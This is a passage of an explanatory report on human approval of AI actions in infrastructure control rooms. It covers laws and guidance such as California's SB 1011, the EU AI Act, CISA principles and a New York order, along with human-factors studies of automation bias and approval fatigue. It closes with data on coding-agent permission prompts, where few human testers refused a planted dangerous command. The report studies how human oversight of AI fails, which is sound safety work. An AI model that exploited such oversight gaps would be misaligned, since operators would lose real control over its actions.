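McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which covered only energy utilities but included private ones. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), the bill told the California Public Utilities Commission to adopt standards for electricity and gas companies by January 2028, rather than imposing an approval step directly. The standards had to include human review and approval of AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a "material operational impact". This could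 mean approving each action or approving the AI system once before the company starts using it. The analysis suggests the commission might need to decide case by case.

The new bill had stronger requirements on staff competence than SB 833. It would have required companies to identify the jobs that AI affected and describe how they would train and retain the employees, and it would have barred them from using AI to displace staff needed for safe and reliable service. Unions, including several locals of the Utility Workers Union of America, sponsored the bill. McNerney presented it as protection against both job losses and AI errors that cause outages.

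This time opponents attacked the core of the proposal, arguing that the commission wasn't equipped to regulate AI and might hold back useful tools. The California Chamber of Commerce said the definition of AI was so broad that it would probably cover power-plant controls and outage management systems that utilities have used for decades. If a rule covered this older automation and required a person to approve each of its actions, equipment that has to respond in seconds couldn't do so. Publicly owned utilities in Southern California objected to having to adopt matching policies even if they used no AI.

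SB 1011 passed three committees, but not unanimously. On 28 May 2026, before the full Senate had voted, McNerney asked to move it to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). California's two-year legislative session ended in November, so a legislator would have to reintroduce either bill.

### The EU AI Act requires oversight, not approval

The European Union's AI Act is already law, though its rules on "high-risk" AI do not apply yet. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

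- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

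Article 26 requires deployers, the companies that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it poses a serious risk. The two articles impose duties of intervention and competence, but neither requires an operator to approve each action that an AI takes on a power grid.

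Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no such requirement for infrastructure, so an EU grid company that copied Swissgrid's autopilot could comply without an approval step, provided that its operators could oversee and stop the software.

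Article 14 also covers only part of what an operator needs to understand. It deals directly with the operator's mental model of the AI, and less directly with situation awareness, since spotting an abnormal output usually requires some knowledge of the grid. It does not require operators to be able to take over from the AI. A system for sorting job applications can simply be stopped, but when someone stops an AI that controls a grid, demand for electricity continues and an operator has to run the grid.

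### Which infrastructure AI does the EU law cover?

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III's list of high-risk uses has an entry for AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not cover railways or air traffic, whose equipment the EU regulates under separate laws. Deutsche Bahn's tools for advising dispatchers would therefore not be high-risk under this entry.

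How the Act applies to power and water companies depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A pressure alarm fits that description better than software that sets pump speeds.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the question in May 2026. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, an AI system can qualify because its purpose is to prevent harm, or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The second test could cover the pump software, and perhaps a tool that advises on switching if a bad plan could cause dangerous outages. However, the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in *Critical Infrastructure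 Spotlight* that the draft makes the category narrow, because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so a company can't avoid that category just by adding a human approval step, according to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. An advisory tool could therefore be high-risk even if an operator must approve each of its suggestions.

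The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so companies still had no official EU standard for showing that human oversight is effective.

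### Guidance from CISA and an order in New York

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* addresses control rooms more directly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published this voluntary guidance in December 2025. It recommends involving operators and engineers in decisions, especially critical ones, and limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop.

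The agencies' approach is more selective than SB 833's. When AI only makes recommendations, a company can review them through its existing process for approving changes. When AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest adding points for human intervention that depend on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state. An operator might then let a pump controller make ordinary adjustments but have to decide what it should do when the pressure approaches a limit. This would avoid hundreds of routine approvals but give the operator less contact with the system before a difficult decision.

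CISA also recommends that companies be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, which would help operators intervene. To build competence, it advises companies to teach staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. On the *Royal Majesty*, this would have meant checking the GPS position against the Loran-C position.

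The agencies warn that relying heavily on AI can reduce situation awareness and erode manual skills. They also list maintaining human training as a benefit of human oversight, but cite no evidence that approving decisions keeps people in practice. This benefit is plausible if oversight includes working through problems independently, but much less so if the operator only clicks "accept".

New York's regulators didn't know what AI the state's utilities were using, so they began with an inquiry. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive, reports that the state's Public Service Commission opened the inquiry on 17 September 2026 and that it covers gas, water and electric utilities. According to the article, the commission's order requires each utility to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose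 its policies and procedures for them. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

New York utilities must report their AI use twice a year and state whether they use generative AI or older kinds of machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, in mid-November. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory of its AI use.

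The order requires reporting, but it doesn't require anyone to approve an AI's action, be able to stop it or pass a test. Reporting still matters because regulators can hardly decide where an approval step belongs if they don't know which systems exist. California had run into the same problem. When its Department of Technology surveyed 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, all 198 that replied reported having none. The Assembly committee found this hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in agencies that manage infrastructure.

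Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls, but it does not require a person to approve the system's actions. The act mainly limits the state's power to restrict the use of computing.

### Does any rule test the approver's understanding?

Older rules for control-room staff come closest to requiring operator understanding. NERC's mandatory standards require North American grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with operators who have passed a certification exam, and to verify that those operators can perform their assigned tasks. EU rules also require grid companies to train and certify control-room staff. US states license water-plant operators by examination, and the EU licenses air traffic controllers and requires regular assessments of their competence. The US Federal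 Railroad Administration adopted a certification rule for train dispatchers in 2024. Reactor operators and airline pilots must also meet practice requirements.

These duties concern competence, and they leave room for much automatic action. Grid software has long adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds without anyone approving each change. One approval duty in NERC's standards is relevant to the 2003 blackout. Grid companies must give their operators the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and analysis tools. This duty covers work by the people who maintain the software, not the software's own decisions.

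| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Approve each action | Be able to intervene | Keep competent staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833 | Not enacted | Yes, unless "substantially disruptive" | Monitoring only | Annual training for oversight personnel |
| SB 1011 | Not enacted | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator | Training and retention |
| EU AI Act, Annex III infrastructure | Applies from December 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
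| CISA guidance | Voluntary | For critical decisions | Yes | Yes |
| New York order | In force | No | No | No |
| NERC standards | In force | No, except for tool outages | Duty to act to keep the grid reliable | Certification and checks on tasks |

Neither California bill included a test of what approvers understood. The EU requires the people who oversee infrastructure AI to be competent but prescribes no exam for them. Certification exams mostly test knowledge of the grid, the water plant or the traffic rules. An operator could have passed one years before the company installed its AI, so the certificate is little evidence of how well the operator understands the AI's behavior.

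None of these rules requires a check of what operators know when they approve a proposal. The closest NERC rule requires grid companies to ensure that current conditions, and what would happen if a component failed, are assessed at least once every 30 minutes. Software or an outside service can provide this assessment, and the operator may not have looked at it before approving a proposal.

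## Does approving each decision keep the operator's understanding up to date?

When lawmakers require approval but no check of what the operator knows, they assume that approving decisions keeps the operator informed. Researchers tested parts of that assumption in the 1990s and 2000s, mostly with students at computer screens and pilots in simulators. Their results are mixed, partly because "approval" can mean anything from choosing among several plans to pressing a button without the power to refuse.

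### The case for approval

An approval step breaks up the long quiet periods in which supervisors stop watching. An operator who receives a switching plan every half hour has to turn their attention to the grid at least that often. They also have a specific question to answer, such as whether a particular coupler can safely open now, which is easier to concentrate on than a general duty to monitor.

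The approval step also alerts operators to changes that the automation might otherwise make without their noticing. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes one such change on the Boeing 757. When a pilot selects a different landing runway in the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it, the computer deletes the altitude limits entered for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the limits useless. But if air traffic control only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway, the limits still apply, and a pilot who hasn't noticed the deletion may break them. If deletions required the pilot's approval, the pilot would at least have a chance to reject them.

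The approval step also comes at a good time. Olson, a US Air Force officer who studied how pilots work with automation, argues that people are bad at noticing when they need to step in once the automation is acting. Procedures should therefore help them catch errors earlier, while they are still giving it instructions. Approval happens at about that point, before any breaker opens or pump starts.

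Approval might even improve understanding by relieving the operator of detail. Olson cites research suggesting that pilots can become more aware of their general route and its hazards when automation handles the details of flying. A grid operator who doesn't have to work out a switching sequence could likewise spend the time looking at the weather or tomorrow's maintenance.

Whether operators get these benefits depends on what they do between seeing a proposal and accepting it, and some researchers expected them to do too little. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) called accepting or rejecting a computer's actions "passive information processing" and listed it with supervising and monitoring as a role that takes people out of direct control. An approver scans displays, much like someone monitoring the system,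 while a person in control also plans, chooses an action and carries it out. Kaber and Endsley thought that people who stop doing these tasks lose track of the process, even if they can still accept or reject each action.

### Consent, veto and full automation compared

Endsley and Kiris included management by consent in their 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants worked on a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The experiment had five conditions:

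- participants decided alone;
- the system made a recommendation and participants decided;
- the system decided but waited for participants to agree;
- the system acted unless participants vetoed its decision;
- the system decided and acted without them.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make decisions without it. Endsley and Kiris measured how long these decisions took and questioned participants to assess how well they understood the situation. People who had been working with automation were slower to decide, and the slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. They still knew the basic facts but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the task. Similarly, a control-room operator might be able to read out the loading on every line without realising that one of them is now the last spare route into a city.

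Both losses were greater under full automation than at the levels in between, which included consent. This supports having an approval step rather than letting the system act entirely alone. It does not show that approving decisions preserves as much understanding as doing the work, and it gives little reason to prefer consent to a veto, since the main contrast was between full automation and all the intermediate levels. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness was most likely lost because operators shifted from active to passive processing. If so, approving a decision is better than having no part in it because the approver still does some of the thinking.

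### When handing over the choice helped

Four years later, Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reported a result that is hard to reconcile with this. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which boxes of different sizes and colours moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. Participants earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the deadline. They could never eliminate all the boxes, so they had to decide which ones to let go. Kaber and Endsley's earlier paper describes the same task and identifies the participants as university students.

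The researchers split the work into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each part to the student, the computer or both, which gave ten levels of automation (a different scale from Sheridan and Verplank's). Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

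The levels differed only on the second kind of question, such as which boxes had priority and which were already done. The students answered these questions better when the computer made the selection or shared in it, a pattern seen in six of the ten levels.

| Level | Who generates options | Who selects | Who carries it out | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Lower |
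| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Higher |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Lower |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |

Blended decision making is the closest to an approval step. The computer picks an option and carries it out if the person consents, but the person can also choose a different one. So in this experiment, people had a better understanding with something like an approval step than with manual control.

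Kaber and Endsley attributed this to workload. Students who had to monitor the screen, devise a strategy and select every box had little time left to take in what was happening. When the computer did the selecting, they had more time for this. Supporters of approval hope for this benefit, but students also understood the task better under full automation, when nobody asked for their consent. The improvement seems to have come from letting the computer choose, and consenting may have added nothing.

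Understanding the screen also did not mean that students were ready to take over. They were slowest to recover from a failure at the levels where they or the computer lined up boxes in advance. The researchers thought these students were slow to react when the computer stopped because they were concentrating on future tasks. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk, Endsley described people in this position as the "most out-of-the-loop". An operator who approves a 24-hour pumping schedule in the evening is also lining up work in advance. They may understand the schedule well when they approve it but still be slow to notice at three in the morning that the pumps have stopped following it.

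The two experiments probably got different results because one task overloaded people much more than the other. Taking some of the work away from people gives them time to look when boxes are expiring every few seconds, but mostly removes their reason to look when decisions come one at a time. Olson similarly concludes from other cockpit research that automation can help pilots detect failures if it reduces their workload without reducing the feedback they get. Workload in a control room varies, so the same approval step could help an operator during a storm but make them less attentive on a quiet day.

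### Executing a plan the pilot cannot change

In an experiment published in 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman compared active control with passive monitoring more directly. Air traffic controllers either directed aircraft themselves or only monitored them, as they might if pilots were free to choose their own routes. In heavy traffic, the controllers who were only monitoring took longer to notice that aircraft were on course to come too close. But a passive monitor has even less to do than an approver, because the monitor doesn't have to make a decision.

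Dao, Brandt and colleagues came closer to testing an approval step in *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (2009). They showed airline pilots a traffic display on which the pilot's own aircraft was going to pass too close to another. In one condition, software proposed a new route, and pilots had to evaluate it and then execute it without changes. In another, they could accept the proposed route or modify it by stretching and bending it on the screen. In a manual condition, they drew a new route themselves without a proposal.

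Pilots had up to 90 seconds to deal with each conflict. After each scenario, which lasted about three minutes, they answered three questions about past, present or future traffic. The display stayed on, so they could look up answers they didn't know. The researchers expected pilots who already knew the answer, or knew where to find it, to respond faster. They analysed the results of 12 pilots and excluded five others who had difficulty learning the tools.

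| What pilots did | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Executed the software's route unchanged | 73% | 27.2 seconds |
| Accepted or modified the software's route | 69% | 19.6 seconds |
| Drew their own route | 72% | 18.2 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could have been due to chance, but pilots who could only execute the software's route took about 50% longer to answer than those who drew their own. They could find the information, but apparently couldn't recall it as readily. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the extra work of drawing a route would leave pilots with the worst awareness.

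This evidence is weaker, though, because every pilot did the unchangeable condition first, before learning to use the route-drawing tool. Dao and colleagues checked whether the pilots were just short of practice and found that they were no faster in the second half of that condition than in the first. That makes practice a less likely explanation, but learning the tool could have taught the pilots to read the display better.

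The pilots in the first condition also couldn't reject the route. A real approval step lets the operator reject a plan, which might make them examine it more closely. These pilots were more like an operator who has accepted the last 500 proposals and expects to accept the next one. The pilots who could modify the route did about as well as those who planned one from scratch, which suggests that being able to work on a proposal matters more than who made it. The results don't show how much of this came from changing the route and how much from knowing that they could.

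Pilots were worst at questions about how the traffic would develop. They got 58% of these right, compared with 78% for questions about the past and the present. Dao and colleagues suggest this may be because the route-drawing tool automatically checked new routes for conflicts, so pilots could concentrate on the immediate problem and had little need to think further ahead. Similarly, a control-room screen that shows the projected effect of a switching plan is useful, but operators might stop making their own projections.

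### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied when management by consent breaks down. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions about matters such as altitude, speed or route. The automation proposed goals and actions for following each clearance, and the pilots decided whether to allow them. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

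Some were goal conflicts, in which the clearance itself was wrong for the situation. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the clearance made sense but the automation carried it out badly. The automation might do less than the pilot expected, do more, or do the job in a way the pilot didn't want. The runway change that deletes altitude limits is an example of doing more.

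The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and gave their consent. They did worse under time pressure and were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, especially those in which the automation did more than they expected.

The last result follows from how pilots check automation. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all their instruments. Instead, they work out what the automation should do and look for the indications that would confirm it. They have a good chance of noticing when the automation omits an expected action, because one of those indications is missing. But when it does everything they expected and something extra, every check succeeds, so they may not notice the extra action.

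The same could happen with a switching plan. An operator expects the AI to open a coupler and move a line, and sees both actions in the proposal. If the plan also changes the voltage setting at a neighbouring substation to a wrong value, the operator could miss it even if it is on the screen, because they have no particular reason to look there.

Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance, and from what they said as they worked, that two problems often combined in these descents. The automation gave poor feedback about its goals and actions, and the pilots found it hard to predict what it would do next. Either problem alone might be manageable, because a pilot who knows the automation very well can do without a good display, and a striking display can alert a pilot who had no idea what to expect.

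Olson also reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information needed to detect an error still missed the error. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked much alike. Requiring operators to open the details before clicking "accept" would not have helped these pilots, since they had already opened them.

In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a doctoral dissertation that seems to describe the same experiment, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control also contributed to poor detection, as did low trust in the automation. The first result is expected, since a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second goes against the common idea that sceptical operators make good checkers. A pilot who distrusts the automation might suspect that something is wrong without knowing where to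 look.

The dissertation research also produced more direct evidence about what pilots knew. According to Olson's 2001 account, pilots whose system automatically loaded each clearance into the flight management computer and the autopilot's control panel knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice that a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some responded late or to the wrong problem, for example by trying to fix an autopilot they assumed was faulty.

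A pilot who types in an altitude by hand is likely to compare it with the current altitude, even without meaning to, though the task looks like a chore that automation should remove. Olson doesn't say how large the loss was, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. Still, the example suggests that an approval step can leave an operator knowing less than before if it replaces a manual task that had the operator work with the same numbers.

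### A clear picture of the wrong thing

Olson illustrates the effect of time pressure with the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had accepted an unexpected offer to fly straight in to land, which left them little time to prepare. They meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight management computer. In the computer, "R" stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles in the opposite direction. The aircraft began to turn around while descending among mountains, and the crew took almost a minute to realise that they were far off course.

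The instruction was the pilots' own, so they were not approving a computer's plan. But what they did next shows how someone can understand a proposal and still misunderstand the situation. In the talk from 2000, Endsley pointed out that the crew solved the sideways part of the problem by turning back towards the right course. They knew their altitude, but they kept descending and gave no sign of knowing how close the mountains were. The navigation display showed the route clearly but not the height of the terrain.

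Endsley called the awareness that the display supported "local" because it served the single goal of following a path. "Global" awareness covers several goals and lets a person see when a different one should take priority. Approval screens tend to support local awareness, since their purpose is to present one action and its effects. A grid operator's screen might show convincingly that a plan relieves an overloaded line. It could easily leave out the maintenance crew in the substation, or the storm that will make spare capacity in the west tonight's priority.

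### Why judging a plan can teach less than making one

An operator who makes a plan also learns from the options that fail. The senior operator at TenneT, for example, had ruled out two ways of rerouting power before isolating a section of the grid. By then the operator knew that there was no easy way around the overload that afternoon, and roughly how far short each attempt had fallen. If an AI had tried the same two routes and shown only the third solution, the operator could still have checked that solution but would have learned none of this. An hour later, with flows slightly lower, only an operator who had worked through the discarded routes would know which one was worth trying again.

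Psychologists have long known of a simpler version of this difference, the generation effect, in which people remember words better if they produce them than if they only read them. In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina ran three experiments on something closer to approval, in which participants made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI help. The researchers measured whether participants made better decisions and whether they learned anything about nutrition.

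In the first experiment, participants saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation before they chose. They made better decisions than people without help, but they did not learn. The results were the same in the second experiment, where participants made their own choice before seeing the recommendation and explanation. In the third, participants saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves, and they both made better decisions and learned.

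Gajos and Mamykina suggest that participants in the third experiment learned because they had to think about the explanation to reach a decision. Other participants could rely on the recommendation instead. The first experiment resembles an ordinary approval step, in which the AI proposes something, gives its reasons and lets the person decide. A supervisor looking only at the decisions would have thought this arrangement was working well. The second experiment suggests that redesigning approval screens so that people decide first may not be enough to make them learn.

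These experiments are better evidence about the operator's mental model than about situation awareness. Facts about nutrition stay the same, whereas the loading on a line changes by the minute. Someone can fail to learn general rules from a proposal and still notice the current loading while reading it. The participants were also not professionals judging proposals in their own field. A grid operator with fifteen years of experience may already know most of what an explanation contains, or may learn more from it by connecting it with past events. The finding probably applies best to new operators, who would once have learned the grid by planning its switching and might now spend their first years approving an AI's plans.

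Making plans may also reduce operators' understanding. The students in Endsley and Kaber's experiment understood their task least when they had to select the option themselves, and people in a control room during a storm may be in the same position. Performance was also significantly worse when the student and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. These results are a reason not to make operators do all the planning. Judging a plan teaches operators less about how to solve the problem than making one does, but it can leave them more time to look at the rest of the system, if they use the time that way.

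### From cockpits to AI in control rooms

Tests of newer tools, such as GridOptions, often don't measure what operators know after using them. For now, that evidence has to come from the older experiments, some of which apply to control rooms better than others.

Time pressure should matter less in much of grid work. Pilots have minutes to handle several clearances during a descent, whereas an operator reviewing tomorrow's switching plan may have hours. A review that Olson cites found that people under time pressure use less of the available information, give more weight to the sources they consider important and stick to one strategy. A railway dispatcher who receives a new recommendation every minute works in conditions more like the pilots', as would a grid operator whose AI split each plan into a dozen separate approvals.

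The difficulty of forming expectations probably carries over and may well get worse. The 757's computer follows rules that its designers wrote, so a pilot can learn from a manual or an instructor that changing the runway deletes the altitude limits. A trained neural network has no comparable list of rules. If experienced pilots found it hard to predict a system with fixed rules, operators are unlikely to find a learned one easier. Feedback is more promising, because a modern control-room tool can highlight every setting a plan would change, including those the operator didn't expect.

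The researchers who dispute whether automation reduces awareness in skilled work have objected to relying on student participants. That objection applies to Endsley and Kaber's box task, but not to Olson and Sarter's study, in which pilots misjudged the automation of aircraft they were qualified to fly.

None of these experiments shows how well people understand a system after a year of approving its decisions. Endsley and Kaber's students worked for 40 minutes, and the pilots in Dao and colleagues' experiment worked for about four hours. Both groups knew that researchers were testing them, and in Olson and Sarter's experiment every descent contained something wrong. A control room operator might go weeks without seeing a proposal they should refuse. If people read less carefully after many sound proposals, the experiments overestimate how much approvers understand.

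Olson found a hint of how understanding might change over a longer period. Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current type of aircraft (roughly one or two years of airline flying) were the least likely to detect the automation's inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and hadn't yet gained enough experience to make up for it. Control-room operators could reach the same stage a year or two after an AI tool arrives, when their managers may be starting to consider it routine.

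## Do approvers catch wrong proposals?

An approval step also gives the operator a last chance to stop a wrong proposal before any equipment moves. Operators can approve a wrong proposal even when they are well informed, as Olson and Sarter's experienced pilots often did.

Two rates describe how well an approval step works. The detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that the operator rejects. Operators can raise their detection rate just by rejecting more proposals overall, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

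### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working. The EU AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem that an automated aid did not flag, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003 when they took silent alarms as a sign of a healthy grid. An error of commission is following the aid's wrong advice, as an operator does when approving a wrong proposal.

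Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention, as in a busy control room. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

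Experts may be less prone to automation bias than the people who take part in most experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies of AI advice that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on familiar tasks. Error rates from students and online workers therefore probably overstate how often a certified grid operator would follow bad advice, though this doesn't mean that operators would never do so.

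### Looking at the evidence without seeing it

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task closer to control-room work than most studies did. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits, but its valves and sensors sometimes failed. The students then had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and send the matching repair order. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

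One group of 14 worked without help. The other three groups had an aid that diagnosed each fault. One group's aid gave only the diagnosis, another's also listed the actions to take, and the last group's carried out the whole repair if the student confirmed its diagnosis and plan.

All the students had passed a test on diagnosing faults. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before sending a repair order. Checking a diagnosis required opening two to four readings and, for the hardest faults, also adjusting the system and watching how it responded.

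The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the evidence was clear enough for a trained student to interpret. Consent made no measurable difference. Five of the 14 students with the consent aid followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 13 of the 28 who had to carry out the repair themselves. A moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected in groups this small.

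Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

A second experiment tested this with 88 students, all using the consent aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student then answered questions about what they had just seen. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the five who opened them all, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one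 student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

A utility that audited approvals by logging which screens the operator opened would have counted those five students as careful. The log would be more useful for detecting skipped checks. In the first experiment, students with the consent aid checked the simple faults as thoroughly as anyone else but tended to skip the trial adjustment for the hardest ones. A grid operator might similarly read the line loadings beside a proposal and skip the separate voltage study.

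### Why rare errors get through

A mature AI tool might be wrong much less often than once in 19 diagnoses. This is good for the grid, but it makes errors harder for the operator to catch, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report that students sorting images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous missed many more of the cancerous cells when these were rare. One group knew in advance that 10% of its 960 images showed cancerous cells, and missed 51.1% of those cells. Students raised more false alarms when cancerous cells were more common.

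This behaviour is partly reasonable. If nine images in ten are harmless, "harmless" is usually the right answer for a doubtful image, and people learn to give that answer more readily. The same habit would lead an operator to approve a switching plan that looks slightly odd, because the last fifty odd-looking plans turned out to be fine.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. Epping and colleagues took the majority view of seven students, which reduced errors in most conditions but increased misses when only 10% of cells were cancerous. If three independent reviewers each catch an error with probability *p*, the majority catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 48.9%, the rate at which these students caught cancerous cells, that is 48.4%. Whenever each reviewer catches less than half of the errors, a majority vote catches fewer than a single reviewer would. A control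 room could instead let either of two operators block a proposal. That would catch more errors, but it would also stop more sound proposals, and two colleagues who have watched the same AI succeed for a year are likely to miss the same errors.

People may also check a reliable aid less as they gain experience with it. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct diagnosis raises the person's trust, so checking seems less worthwhile. Skipping a check then usually does no harm, which encourages the person to skip the next one. Their results only partly support this. Trust rose while the aid kept working, but students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, and the researchers note that such effects develop over months or years in real work.

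### What does a 97% approval rate show?

Users of AI coding agents answer far more requests than the students did. These agents write software and run commands, and many prompt the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

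A high approval rate does not prove that approvers have stopped checking proposals. If 97% of proposals are harmless, a perfect approver will approve 97% of them. An approver who rejects 3% at random will have the same approval rate but catch only about 3% of the dangerous proposals. Telling the two apart requires knowing which proposals were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits before starting work. That figure doesn't measure how often they catch wrong plans, since a user may reject a safe plan after thinking of a better one. Plans also give people more to judge than most approval requests do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in current products show a single line with the raw command, the least informative form it reviewed.

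Anthropic measured detection more directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people, not from tracking the same person as they got tired.

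The result also calls for caution because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a 13.6% refusal rate is very low. The overlap is just as discouraging, since the automated check had missed only six of the 143 commands that people refused. In a control room where software already tests every plan against the N-1 rule, an operator who catches only what the software would have caught adds little. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the computer systems that run a live service) themselves.

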